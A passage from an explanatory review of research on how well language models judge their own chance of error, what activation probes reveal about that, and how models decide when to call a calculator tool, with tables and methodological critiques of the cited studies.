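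Falling confidence during an attempt isn't always a useful warning. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its actual success rate. The estimate fell more in successful attempts (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points). A system that stopped whenever confidence dropped would have abandoned many attempts that went on to succeed.

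Asking the reviewing copy to look for bugs reduced overconfidence, but it lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence in good and bad solutions almost equally. A statistical correction improved calibration more, cutting the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 42 points to 1. It couldn't improve how confidence ranked the solutions, so the AUROC would still be 0.58.

### Ratings of difficulty and effort

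A developer could instead ask the model how hard a problem is. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) asked 38 models to answer 60 graduate economics problems and, in separate requests, to rate each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it. Some versions of the problems contained an irrelevant passage.

| Difficulty according to the model | Accuracy on the plain version | Drop in accuracy with an irrelevant passage |
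|---|---|---|
| Easiest quarter | 66.6% | 17.6 points |
| Second quarter | 67.7% | 14.3 points |
| Third quarter | 59.4% | 10.2 points |
| Hardest quarter | 38.1% | 6.1 points |

The ratings separated the hardest problems from the rest but hardly distinguished among the others. Their correlation with accuracy was only −0.185. Pooling the models may partly explain why it was so weak, since one model can use a 7 to mean what another means by a 5.

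The irrelevant passage lowered accuracy by about 12 points on average, but the models rated the problems slightly easier with it than without it. This difference in ratings isn't statistically significant, and a difficulty rating isn't the same as confidence in an answer, so the title overstates the evidence. The ratings do show that a problem can become harder for models without their rating it as harder.

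Repeating the question wouldn't have revealed the problem either. When Akimitsu didn't ask for an explanation, the irrelevant passage cut accuracy from 55% to 44%, but the answers were just as consistent across five attempts. However, the models always chose their most probable token, which makes answers more alike than random sampling would.

Ratings of effort may work better than ratings of confidence. In *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026), 12 models attempted 38 kinds of task and then rated their confidence, effort, ability and four other qualities from 1 to 10. The best rating for each model, usually effort or ability, beat confidence by an average of 7 to 10 points of AUROC on a 100-point scale. Choosing the best rating after seeing the results exaggerates the gain. Effort was most useful on tasks that require reasoning, so it is worth testing on arithmetic.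 The models gave these ratings after answering, so the ratings would be more useful for deciding whether to check an answer than whether to attempt one.

### Longer reasoning can increase overconfidence

In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied four reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. The models often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers, and they became more overconfident when they reasoned for longer.

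This seems to contradict LifeEval, where reasoning models' confidence correlated at 0.94 with the actual probability, compared with 0.48 for other models. But the two studies make different comparisons. In LifeEval, Michael and colleagues compared different models on a task where reasoning helps to estimate the probability. Mei and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning on general questions, where a longer argument for a wrong answer can make it look more convincing.

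Some of the increase in confidence on wrong answers could also be a selection effect. If longer reasoning corrects the errors a model was unsure about, the remaining errors will have higher average confidence, even if the model's confidence in each of them hasn't changed.

Asking models to look for flaws in their earlier reasoning doesn't reliably improve their calibration. When Mei and colleagues tried this, calibration improved for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but got worse for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

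### Why one exam study found good calibration

Results were much more favourable in *Alvorada-Bench* (Godoy, 2025), where twenty models answered 4,515 multiple-choice questions from Brazilian university entrance exams and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. More than 90% of their high-confidence answers were right, and accuracy fell steadily as confidence fell.

The choice of questions could explain much of the difference. The models got 81% of these questions right on average. A model that always stated 85% confidence would be overconfident by 4 points here, but by 50 points on the software tasks if it solved 35% of them, as GPT-5.2-Codex did. Michael and colleagues found a similar effect within a single study, where the same models tended to be underconfident on easy science and reading questions and overconfident on difficult logic problems.

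A constant stated confidence of 85% can't explain why accuracy fell with confidence in Godoy's study. The exams contained visible clues to difficulty, such as the subject. Average accuracy was 94% in the human sciences and 63% in mathematics, so a model could separate its right answers from its wrong ones fairly well just by being less confident about mathematics. That wouldn't help it distinguish a four-digit multiplication from a five-digit one. The exams are also public, and models may have been confident and correct about questions they had seen in training.

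### Confidence and the number of digits

Few studies plot confidence directly against the number of digits. The closest is *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024), in which Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo measured how much probability three small models assigned to the correct first and last digits of a product. They ran each model repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off and averaged the results over ten products of each size. The table shows the results for Llama 2-13B.

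| Digits in each factor | Probability of the correct first digit | Probability of the correct last digit | The same, when given all the earlier digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 78% | 82% |
| 3 | 72% | 40% | 68% |
| 4 | 78% | 29% | 56% |
| 5 | 86% | 13% | 43% |

The last digit of 592 × 392 should be easier to get than the first, because it requires only 2 × 2 = 4, while the first digit can depend on the whole calculation. But rounding to 600 × 400 is enough to get the first digit here, and Gambardella and colleagues think the models use a shortcut of this kind. A developer who looked only at the probability of the first digit would see no sign of the model's limits.

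These figures give the probability of the correct digit, which may not be the digit the model writes. At 13%, the model could be spreading the remaining probability over several digits or putting most of it on one wrong digit. Its token probabilities would provide a warning only in the first case.

A fuller test could use CalibratedMath, a benchmark from *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022). It has 24 levels of addition that differ in number of digits and format.

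In LifeEval, confidence fell 56% as much as accuracy, which gives a rough idea of what such a test might find. If GPT-5.4's confidence in its multiplication fell in the same proportion, starting from an accurate 96% for factors of three and four digits, it would state about 80% for two four-digit factors, where its fitted accuracy is 68%, and 49% for factors of four and five digits, where its accuracy is 12%. With λ = 4 and a threshold of 80%, it would rightly abstain on the longer product but wrongly answer the shorter one. Such a model would avoid most errors far beyond its boundary but keep making them near it.

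Confidence may fall even less at exceptions to date rules because, like the irrelevant passage in Akimitsu's problems, they don't make a question look harder. Researchers could test this by changing only the year in a question, from 2096 to 2100, and comparing the drop in accuracy with the drop in stated confidence.

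## Does the model register internally that a case is beyond it?

A model may express too much confidence near the limit of its competence either because it has no information about its risk of error or because it has that information and doesn't use it. To find out which, researchers examine the model's *activations*, the thousands of numbers that each layer computes for each token.

### How a probe works

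A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read information from activations. To build one that predicts errors, the researcher asks the model many questions, records the activations at one layer and one token, and labels each recording by whether the model's answer was right. A *linear* probe multiplies each number in the activations by a weight and adds up the results. Training adjusts these weights, without changing the model, until high totals go with right answers and low totals with wrong ones.

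*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne et al., 2025) uses an even simpler method. It takes the model's average activations on questions the model got right and subtracts the average on those it got wrong. This gives a direction, and the further a new question's activations lie along it, the more likely the model should be to answer correctly.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives an example from image models that count objects. Probes could read the count from certain activations in the final layer, yet replacing those activations didn't change the model's answer. Replacing activations in the middle layers did change the answer, although probes could read little about the count from them.

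Researchers check probes in two ways. They can train a second probe on randomly shuffled labels, which it can only memorize, and measure how much better the real probe does. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) calls this difference "selectivity". They can also remove the information from the activations and see whether the model's behavior changes. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), earlier work that used this second method found that a probe's accuracy does not necessarily reflect how much the model uses the information.

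### Forecasts before the answer

Researchers can use a probe to try to predict, before the model starts to answer, whether a question is too hard for it, or to try to detect whether a particular answer is wrong.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained forecasting probes on trivia questions for six open models and then tested them on other subjects. On simple arithmetic, such as "What is 5 plus 2?", the probes had an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.86, which was better than the model's stated confidence for five of the six. On school maths word problems, the probes were close to chance, at 0.50 to 0.60.

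A probe trained on trivia may have learned to detect something like familiarity, since obscure people and long numbers are both rare in training text. It can't have learned a rule about the length of numbers from trivia. Detecting familiarity would help with simple sums but not with word problems, where the difficulty is in the steps.

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes directly on maths problems. For GPT-OSS-20B with little reasoning, the probe's AUROC was 0.78. At a high reasoning setting, the model's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the probe's AUROC fell to 0.64. A non-linear probe still reached 0.76, so some of the information remained in a less accessible form.

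They also compared human and model difficulty on about 4,000 competition problems that students had taken. Probes on the model's activations predicted how hard the problems were for students (a correlation of 0.83 to 0.87) better than they predicted the model's own success rate (0.40 to 0.64).

### Errors in three-digit addition

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, tested Google's small Gemma 2 2B on adding pairs of three-digit numbers with sums below 1,000. Their probe read the model's activations at the equals sign and detected errors just before the model wrote the first digit of the answer.

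The model got only 3,329 of 319,972 sums wrong, and the first digit was wrong in all but one of these, so Sun and colleagues focused on that digit. They selected 800 sums, balanced between right and wrong answers, and trained one kind of probe to predict the digit the model would write and another to predict the correct digit. In the last few layers, the best probes of both kinds were right more than 90% of the time. The probes for the correct digit must therefore often have found it when the model was about to write a different one.

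The digits appear to lie around a circle in the activations. A probe that measured the angle, with 36 degrees per digit, worked about as well as more complex probes, while a probe that treated the digits as points on a straight line failed.

If the two probes disagree, the model is probably about to make a mistake. Most error detectors that use this disagreement, or that were trained directly on right and wrong answers, were more than 90% accurate, and some approached 95%.

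A probe could do the addition itself instead of finding the result in the activations. Sun and colleagues tested this at layer 5 of 26, where probes could read the digits of both numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy. Probes couldn't read the sum well until much later layers, which suggests they weren't just adding the digits. Sun and colleagues cautiously conclude that the later layers contain partial and noisy information about the correct answer.

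Without further training, the detectors were also about 85% accurate on word problems in which the model wrote each step as an equation. When the model reasoned in ordinary sentences, the best detector, trained on sums of three- to five-digit numbers, was 72% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

The detector found errors that the model usually couldn't fix. When it flagged a step, Sun and colleagues told the model that the step looked suspicious and had it try again. The model corrected at most 11.8% of the 178 errors the detector had found, so it would be better to use a calculator for flagged steps.

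The detectors would also raise many false alarms in ordinary use, because the model gets only about 1% of these sums wrong. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 95% of right answers and 95% of wrong ones. In 10,000 sums, it would flag 99 of the 104 errors along with about 495 correct answers, so five out of six flags would be false alarms. That rate is acceptable if each flag triggers a calculator call, but not if each flag produces a warning for the user.

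### Why a model may fail to check its own sum

The probes found the correct answer in late layers. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) offer a reason why a model's own checking may miss that answer. They gave four small models word problems with solutions, such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", and asked them to judge whether each solution was valid.

Each test pair had one correct solution and one with an error. When the error was in only one place, such as 16 apples after a correct sum, three of the models judged between 86% and 99% of pairs correctly, and Qwen2.5-1.5B judged about 60% correctly. When the sum and the number of apples were both given as 16, Qwen2.5-1.5B's score fell to 12%, and the other models had great difficulty too. Yet all four models always got the sum right when they had to complete the equation themselves.

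To explain this, Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for the *circuit*, or set of connections in the network, that produces the judgment. In *patching*, a researcher runs the model on a solution with an error and on one without, copies some of the activations from the first run into the second, and checks whether the verdict changes to "invalid". Using a faster approximation of this method, Bertolazzi and colleagues found that between 100 and 900 connections, less than 0.1% of the total, were enough to reproduce almost all of each model's behaviour.

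The circuits rely on *consistency heads*, which are attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that respond strongly when the digits of the calculated result match those of the final answer. They compare 16 with 16, regardless of the sum that came before. Patching six of these heads greatly changed how often the models caught errors in which both numbers were wrong but matched.

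The comparison happens mainly in the middle layers, but the correct sum becomes readable only in higher ones. The middle layers can't get the sum from an earlier token either, because attention in each layer can access earlier tokens only at that same depth. To test this, the researchers added Qwen2.5-1.5B's layer 22 activations at the first digit of the result to layer 1 at the second digit. This raised accuracy on the matching errors by about 81 percentage points.

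A model might get the same benefit by writing out its own calculation before judging, since the written digits are fed back into the network at the first layer. But all this evidence comes from sums of two single-digit numbers in models with at most 3.8 billion parameters, and larger models may check their work differently.

### From recognizing the need for a tool to calling it

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use a calculator when they need one, in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*. They had each of four models answer every problem ten times without the calculator, with some randomness in the sampling. They counted the calculator as necessary for a model on a given problem if the model got at least one of the ten answers wrong.

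This definition is strict and depends partly on luck. A model that is right 95% of the time on a problem has only a 60% chance of getting all ten answers right. A tool also counts as necessary more often when there are more runs, rising from an average of 26% of the arithmetic problems with five runs to 35% with fifteen.

The 4,000 arithmetic problems ranged from 21 + 59 to 867 × 671 and included chains of up to 39 numbers. In a separate run, Cheng and colleagues gave the models a calculator and recorded whether they called it.

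| Model | Needed and called | Needed but not called | Called but not needed | Neither | Total mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 11.0% | 3.5% | 38.2% | 47.4% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.3% | 14.5% | 12.0% | 67.1% | 26.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.5% | 30.1% | 8.4% | 51.1% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.2% | 39.0% | 15.0% | 32.9% | 54.0% |

The total mismatch is a poor measure of safety because it counts missed calls and unnecessary calls equally. Qwen3-4B has the lowest total but didn't call the calculator for 70% of the problems where it needed one. Qwen3-8B missed only 24%, and most of its mismatches were unnecessary calls, which usually do little harm. A missed call doesn't always lead to a wrong answer either, since a problem counts as needing the tool even if the model fails it only one time in ten.

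Cheng and colleagues then trained one linear probe to predict whether the model needed the tool and another to predict whether the model would call it. They measured accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. On arithmetic, the first probe scored above 0.4 in many middle and late layers of most models. It worked less well on 817 factual questions with a search tool, where mismatches ranged from 30.8% to 41.8%.

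Each probe's weights define a direction in the activations. If information about necessity drove the decision to call, the two directions should be similar. Cheng and colleagues compared them by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles (*orthogonal*). In the two Qwen models, the directions were somewhat similar in intermediate layers. But in the late layers at the last token of the question, where the model determines its next token, they were nearly orthogonal in all the models. In the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, the similarity on arithmetic was −0.018 in the final layer. When the directions are nearly orthogonal, moving the activations along the necessity direction would leave the call probe's prediction almost unchanged.

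Near-orthogonality is weaker evidence than it sounds. Any two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are likely to be almost orthogonal. A probe's weights also depend on what else varies in the activations, so probes for two related signals can have very different weights.

To find where the mismatches arise, Cheng and colleagues compared whether the model needed the tool for each problem, what the necessity probe predicted at the last layer, and whether the model called the tool. In most mismatches, the probe correctly predicted whether the tool was needed but the model did the opposite, often even when the probe's confidence was very high. They call this a "knowing-doing gap".

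Only the "doing" half of this claim has causal support. Pushing the activations along the call direction reversed 94.5% to 100% of the wrong decisions on arithmetic. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for the "knowing" half is still correlational. When the researchers asked the models directly whether they needed a tool, the answers were much less accurate than the probe, with coefficients between 0.07 and 0.23.

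A developer can still use the probe to make the decision. On new arithmetic problems, forcing the models to follow it cut mismatches from 41.6% to 9.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 37.8% to 14.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Never calling the calculator would have achieved most of Qwen3-8B's improvement, cutting its mismatches to about 14%. The same rule would have left Llama-3.1-8B at about 41%, so for that model the probe did distinguish between problems.

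### Risk that the model may be unable to read

Cheng and colleagues' account suggests that many errors could be prevented if the model made better use of information it already has. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, argues that part of the risk of error produces no internal signal that the model could detect.

The argument compares the probability that the model gives each possible next token, p_M, with the probability from a stronger model, p_O. Their disagreement about a token is δ = log p_M − log p_O. Averaged over the tokens the model might choose, the squared disagreement splits into two parts:

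average of δ² = (average of δ)² + variance of δ

Chakrabarti calls the first part bias and the second risk. Suppose the model gives two tokens 50% each. If the stronger model does the same, both parts are zero. If the stronger model gives them 90% and 10%, the average of δ is 0.51 and its variance is 1.21. The model's own probabilities are the same in both cases, so no calculation based on them alone can tell the cases apart.

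This is correct, but it proves less than Chakrabarti concludes. The bias also differs between the two cases, so the algebra doesn't show that risk alone is unreadable. A model's uncertainty can also help predict its errors without determining them. For example, a calibrated model's probabilities predict how often the model will be right, even though they don't contain the right answer.

Chakrabarti studied long factual answers from models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. When a model made its first unsupported claim, its uncertainty and the risk of error rose together. Its uncertainty then halved within one token, while the risk took three to five tokens to halve. Another common way to detect errors is to compare the meanings of repeated answers. That signal was 28% to 34% weaker for unsupported claims that directly followed another one than for the first in a series, and the follow-on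 claims were almost four times as common as the first ones.

Something similar could happen in a long calculation if a model gets a partial product wrong and then confidently builds on it, though Chakrabarti didn't test arithmetic or written reasoning. The argument also concerns only the model's output probabilities. Activations contain much more information, and Chakrabarti leaves open whether the risk can be found there.

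*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) suggests that a model can register internally, at least in part, that a problem is beyond it. A probe on the activations from the first step of written reasoning predicted with an AUROC of 0.79 whether the model would succeed, almost as well as a probe on the whole reasoning. The study concludes that this signal is missing from the text, because the probe did better than a classifier based on word frequencies. But such a classifier can't check a calculation, so the first step might still contain a visible mistake that it missed.

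### Does the probe detect the boundary or just long numbers?

Cheng and colleagues point out that the difficulty of an arithmetic problem is visible in the expression itself, so their necessity probe might mostly detect long numbers and long chains. The "knowledge" that the model fails to act on would then be only that the problem is long.

Similar shortcuts exist for factual questions. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, predicted the errors of Llama-3-8B with a tiny separate model that saw only the questions. On one dataset, it reached an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.89 for a probe on Llama's own activations. When the test questions came from different subject areas than the training questions, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.70. Most of the probe's success on the original subjects thus came from cues in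 the questions, but it still outperformed the tiny model by about 12 points on the new ones.

In Lugoloobi and colleagues' maths tests, question length alone gave an AUROC of 0.62 for GPT-OSS-20B with little reasoning, well below the probe's 0.78. For the small Qwen2.5-1.5B, though, length scored higher than the linear probe in one setting (0.73 versus 0.68).

A test for arithmetic could use sums of the same length. Under Bie and colleagues' coin-flip model, accuracy should still vary with the number of close carries. A language model that gets each close carry wrong 5% of the time should be right on almost all 12-digit sums with no close carries, and on 74% of those with six. A probe that detects only length would score all these sums about the same. Since a probe might learn to count carries, the researcher should also give a simple classifier the length and the number of carries, and measure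 how much adding the probe improves its predictions.

The next step would be to compare two models on problems with the same length and number of carries, including some that only the first model solves reliably and some that only the second does. One probe would predict the first model's errors from its own activations, and another would predict the same errors from the second model's activations. If both probes do equally well, they are detecting the difficulty of the problem. If the first does better, the first model's activations contain information about the limits of its own competence.

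A further check would use numbers whose length is a misleading guide to difficulty. GPT-5, for instance, tends to add 60-digit numbers more accurately than 59-digit ones. In an open model with the same pattern, a probe that relies on length would wrongly rate the 60-digit additions as harder.

Detection needs a different test, which compares right and wrong attempts at the same problem so that the question's difficulty can't explain the result. Long or low-probability solutions go wrong more often, so the researcher also has to check what the activations add to those two cues. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used this design on written reasoning. Early in the reasoning, adding activations to question difficulty did little to improve predictions of success across questions, but the activations still helped separate right from wrong answers to the same question.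 The design can't be used for forecasts, because the activations at the end of a question are the same on every attempt.

If a probe passes these tests, removing the information it reads from the activations would show whether the model uses that information to decide whether to call a tool. If the probe adds nothing to what length and carries already predict, a developer can count those with a few lines of code and doesn't need access to the activations.

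## Do models call a tool at the right point, and can they be trained to?

A model with a calculator can err by using it on a problem it would have solved anyway, or by answering unaided when it needed help. An unnecessary call takes time and money and sometimes turns a right answer into a wrong one. A missed call can lead to a wrong answer with no sign that it is wrong. Cheng and colleagues found both errors in all four models they tested, often on problems where a probe had correctly predicted whether the model needed the tool.

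### Need and utility

To tell the two errors apart, Wu and colleagues had each model answer every problem three times: without a tool, with a tool it had to use, and with a tool it could use or ignore. They used the first two answers to determine whether the model should have called the tool, and compared that with its choice in the third.

A model *needs* the tool for a problem if its answer without the tool isn't good enough. The *utility* of a call is the model's score with the tool minus its score without it. When an answer can only be right or wrong, utility is 1 if the call corrects a wrong answer, −1 if it makes a right answer wrong, and 0 otherwise. Utility is then positive only if the model needs the tool, but a model can need the tool and still gain nothing from it, for instance because it can't write a valid request.

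### Three calculator tasks

Wu and colleagues used three sets of problems. GSM-Hard contains 1,319 school word problems in which random large numbers replace the small ones. In one, a robe takes 2,287,720 bolts of blue fibre and half as many of white, and the model has to find the total. The second set contains 1,000 products of several factors, such as 635 × 270 × 229 × 850 × 13. In the third, the model has to square 1,000 numbers with 4 to 40 digits, 22 on average. The table gives the percentage of right answers without the calculator and when the model was forced to call it.

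| Model | Word problems, unaided | Word problems, forced call | Products, unaided | Products, forced call | Squares, unaided | Squares, forced call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 72 | 75 | 99 | 100 | 81 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66 | 64 | 90 | 100 | 11 | 100 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 62 | 57 | 42 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 60 | 56 | 78 | 100 | 0 | 95 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 59 | 55 | 42 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
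| Mistral Small 3.1 | 52 | 28 | 31 | 29 | 0 | 66 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18 | 2 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For bare calculations, five of the seven models did best by always using the calculator. On word problems, all six open models did worse when forced to use it. The test's design may have contributed, because the model had to write its request to the calculator before it wrote out a solution, and it could write at most 512 tokens. The random numbers in the word problems may also have left some without a sensible answer, which would explain why even GPT-5.5 with a calculator missed a quarter of them.

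Llama 3.2 3B shows how far a tool's utility can fall short of the need for it. The model got every square wrong with or without the calculator. On the word problems, forcing a call corrected 10 answers but turned 219 correct answers into wrong ones.

When models could choose whether to use the calculator, most used it far more often than they needed to. GPT-5.5 used it for 66% of the products, although it got 99% of them right unaided. Gemma 3 and Qwen3-30B-Instruct used it for all of them. The extra calls didn't reduce accuracy, since all three models scored 100%. Mistral Small 3.1 made the more serious error of not calling when it needed to. On the squares, a call would have corrected 656 of its answers, but it didn't make the call in 305 of those cases. It also called in 204 cases where the calculator didn't help.

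GPT-5.5 used the calculator for every square, though a call could have helped only with the 19% it got wrong unaided. Wu and colleagues also list 100% as the ideal call rate here, which doesn't fit an unaided score of 81%, so one of these figures may be wrong.

A developer who can't allow a tool call for every problem has to decide which problems get one. Wu and colleagues trained a small network to predict how much each problem needed a call from the activations in a model's last layer, and gave the calls to the problems with the highest predictions. With calls allowed on 40% of the products, this raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's score from 66% to 82% and Gemma 3's from 65% to 78%. The comparison favors the network, because the models' own calls were counted in order until they reached the limit.

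Without a limit on calls, the results were mixed. Four of the six open models scored 100% on the multiplication problems when they decided for themselves whether to call the calculator. The network lowered all four scores because it skipped calls they needed, with Gemma 3 falling to 88% and GPT-OSS-120B to 91%. It helped the two models that used the calculator badly, raising Mistral Small 3.1 from 29% to 39% and Llama 3.2 3B from 0% to 13%. On the word problems, where a call can spoil a right answer, the network raised the scores of five of the six models by 1 to 8 points. Predicting need is therefore worthwhile when calls are scarce, expensive or likely to do harm, but not for a bare calculation by a model that can use a calculator properly.

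### Asking models to call less often

Developers could also try to control tool use through the prompt. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, tested this with a benchmark called When2Tool. It has 18 simulated environments, each with its own tools and three levels of task difficulty. Depending on the environment, tasks require calculation, factual knowledge, or following a procedure, such as tracing a computer program. At the hardest level, many of the facts are invented, so a model can't know them. In three environments, tasks have three steps, each relying on the result of the one before.

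The table gives examples from the arithmetic and date environments. The last column is the average accuracy of six open models across all 18 environments when they had no tools.

| Level | Arithmetic | Dates | Accuracy without tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 + 20 | Days between 3 and 18 January | 69% |
| Medium | (810 × 87) − 85 + 178 | Days between 25 February and 10 March 2024 | 54% |
| Hard | (39006255142 × 342002902703) − 702386298 | Day of the week on 15 August 2027 | 16% |

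Some models find tasks labelled "easy" difficult. Sun and colleagues count Qwen3-1.7B's 864 calls on 750 easy tasks as overuse, but many were probably necessary, because the model got only about 37% of easy tasks right without tools. Llama 3.3 70B is a clearer case of overuse. It made 1,482 calls on the same tasks, although it got about 75% right without tools.

Sun and colleagues varied the instruction about tools. Telling the models to use tools "only if necessary" hardly changed anything. Telling them that tools were expensive and to use them sparingly reduced calls, but on hard tasks as well as easy ones. The table shows the average change from a prompt with no such instruction. Its last row is for a method that uses a probe, described below.

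| Method | Calls per 100 easy tasks | Accuracy on easy tasks | Calls per 100 hard tasks | Accuracy on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Use sparingly" | −55 | −6.3 points | −35 | −11.1 points |
| "Do not use any tools" | −72 | −18.1 points | −69 | −41.4 points |
| Opening sentence chosen by a probe | −66 | −1.1 points | −24 | −0.8 points |

With the "sparingly" prompt, accuracy fell almost three times as much per call saved on hard tasks as on easy ones. A developer who adds such a line to cut expenses may therefore cause the silent errors the tool was meant to prevent.

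Asking the models to consider whether they needed a tool before acting had mixed results. Under the "sparingly" prompt, it halved Qwen3-14B's accuracy loss, from 16.3 to 8.2 points. But under the ordinary prompt, it cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 79.5% to 31.2%. The model wrote that it would call a tool but then never produced a valid call.

### Choosing the model's opening sentence

Sun and colleagues instead use a probe to decide whether to call a tool. They had each model attempt 900 training tasks without tools and labelled a task as needing a tool if the model failed it. They then trained a linear probe to predict this label from the activations of all layers at the last token of the prompt. On new tasks, the probes had AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.96.

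When a new task arrives, the probe estimates the probability that the model needs a tool. If the probability is below a chosen threshold, the software starts the model's reply with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise, it starts the reply with "I need to use a tool for this question." The model continues from there and can still do the opposite. The probe adds less than a millisecond because the model has to compute the activations anyway.

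With the threshold at 50%, this cut calls by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7 percentage points on average, but the results varied a lot between models. Accuracy rose by 5.2 points for Llama 3.3 70B but fell by about 4 points for Qwen3-32B and by 9.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Without the gain for Llama 3.3 70B, the average loss would be about 3 points.

A developer can set the threshold according to how much harm an error would do. For Qwen3-4B, a threshold of 10% gave an accuracy of 91.1% with 99 calls per 100 tasks, 50% gave 88.5% with 58 calls, and 90% gave 74.7% with 29 calls. The 10% threshold used five more calls than the model's usual 94, but it raised accuracy by about 2 points.

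The method can also add calls that a model would have missed. On the three-step tasks, Llama 3.1 8B made 35% more calls at the best threshold, and its accuracy rose from 40% to 60%. Qwen3-4B made 75% fewer calls and became slightly more accurate. Sun and colleagues picked these thresholds after seeing the results, so a developer should expect somewhat smaller gains.

Stated confidence was a worse guide than the probe. When Qwen3-4B rated its confidence from 0 to 100, so many ratings were identical that three of the five cutoffs produced the same behaviour and saved no calls. Asking the model whether it could solve the task, and using the probability it assigned to "No", worked better than the ratings. At about 76 calls per 100 tasks, accuracy was 87.1% with this method and 90.4% with the probe.

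Like Cheng and colleagues' probe, this one may partly detect how hard a task looks. To check, Sun and colleagues trained another probe only to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. At a similar number of calls, it gave 82.2% accuracy, compared with 84.8% for the original probe. The labels based on the model's own failures seem to help, although the easy-or-hard probe also had a third fewer training examples. The original probe may still rely on visible signs of difficulty, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. That would matter little for choosing when to call a calculator, as long as those signs remain reliable.

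This method requires access to the model's activations, so developers who use a closed model through its maker's interface can't apply it. They have to rely on prompts, fixed rules or the model's training.

### Why models call tools they don't need

Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, attribute unnecessary tool calls to models misjudging what they can do unaided and to training that rewards right answers without penalizing calls.

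To test the first explanation, they had models attempt each maths problem 1,024 times without a tool, which gives a precise estimate of how often each model succeeds unaided. They then gave the models a Python interpreter. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls per problem even on problems it almost always solved without the tool, and often made no call on problems it solved unaided less than 20% of the time. So the model made both errors, and its number of calls bore little relation to its ability.

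Calls also seemed to lower accuracy on easy problems. Gemini 3 Pro got 98% of the school problems in its "simple" group right without the tool and 86% with it. Part of this drop arises because Zeng and colleagues chose problems that the model got right in at least half of eight unaided attempts, then used those same attempts to calculate the 98%. Some of those successes were luck, which new attempts wouldn't repeat. But luck is unlikely to explain all of the 12-point drop, since each problem needed at least four successes to be included.

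The second explanation follows from the earlier formula for when to use a tool. If a call deducts no points, a model should call whenever the tool improves its chance of being right, even slightly. Many developers train models with a reward that depends only on the final answer, so calls deduct nothing. When Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way, its calls per AIME problem rose from 2.2 to 6.8.

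This reward can't be the whole explanation, because it should discourage calls that make answers worse. A model might still make such calls if it learned to use tools on hard problems and then also used them on easy ones, or if it overestimated how much the tool would help.

### Training models to be more selective

If models overuse tools because calls carry no penalty, a small penalty should reduce the overuse. Zeng and colleagues gave right answers 1 point and wrong answers −1, and deducted 0.05 from a right answer for each call. The 7B model's calls fell from 5.1 to 1.7 per problem, averaged over three sets of problems.

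| Problems | Accuracy without the penalty | Calls | Accuracy with the penalty | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 92.3% | 2.2 | 92.4% | 0.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 40.0% | 4.5 | 35.8% | 2.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 23.3% | 8.6 | 24.2% | 2.5 |

Most of the calls on school problems were evidently unnecessary. The result is less certain for the harder AIME problems. Each set contains only 30, so the drop of about 4 points on the 2024 set could be due to chance or to the loss of useful calls.

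Zeng and colleagues also tried *preference training*, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. In each pair, the better answer was correct and used few tool calls, while the worse one used many. This training cut calls by 83% for ReTool-32B, a model with earlier training in tool use, and by 23% for Qwen3-8B. ReTool-32B became more accurate on all three sets of problems. Qwen3-8B improved on two, but its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 43% to 33%.

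In *Act Wisely*, Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026) argue against combining accuracy and efficiency in a single reward. A large penalty for tool calls makes the model stop making calls it needs, while a small one is outweighed by differences in accuracy. A wrong answer with no calls can even earn the same reward as a right answer with many calls, in which case training doesn't favor the right answer.

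They solve this by calculating two rewards separately. The model makes 16 attempts at each question. The accuracy reward compares all of them and encourages the right answers. The efficiency reward compares only the right answers with each other. An answer with T calls gets 1/(T + 1), which is 1 for no calls, 1/2 for one and 1/4 for three. If fewer than two attempts are right, the efficiency reward has no effect. A model therefore has to learn to answer a question before it learns to answer it with fewer calls.

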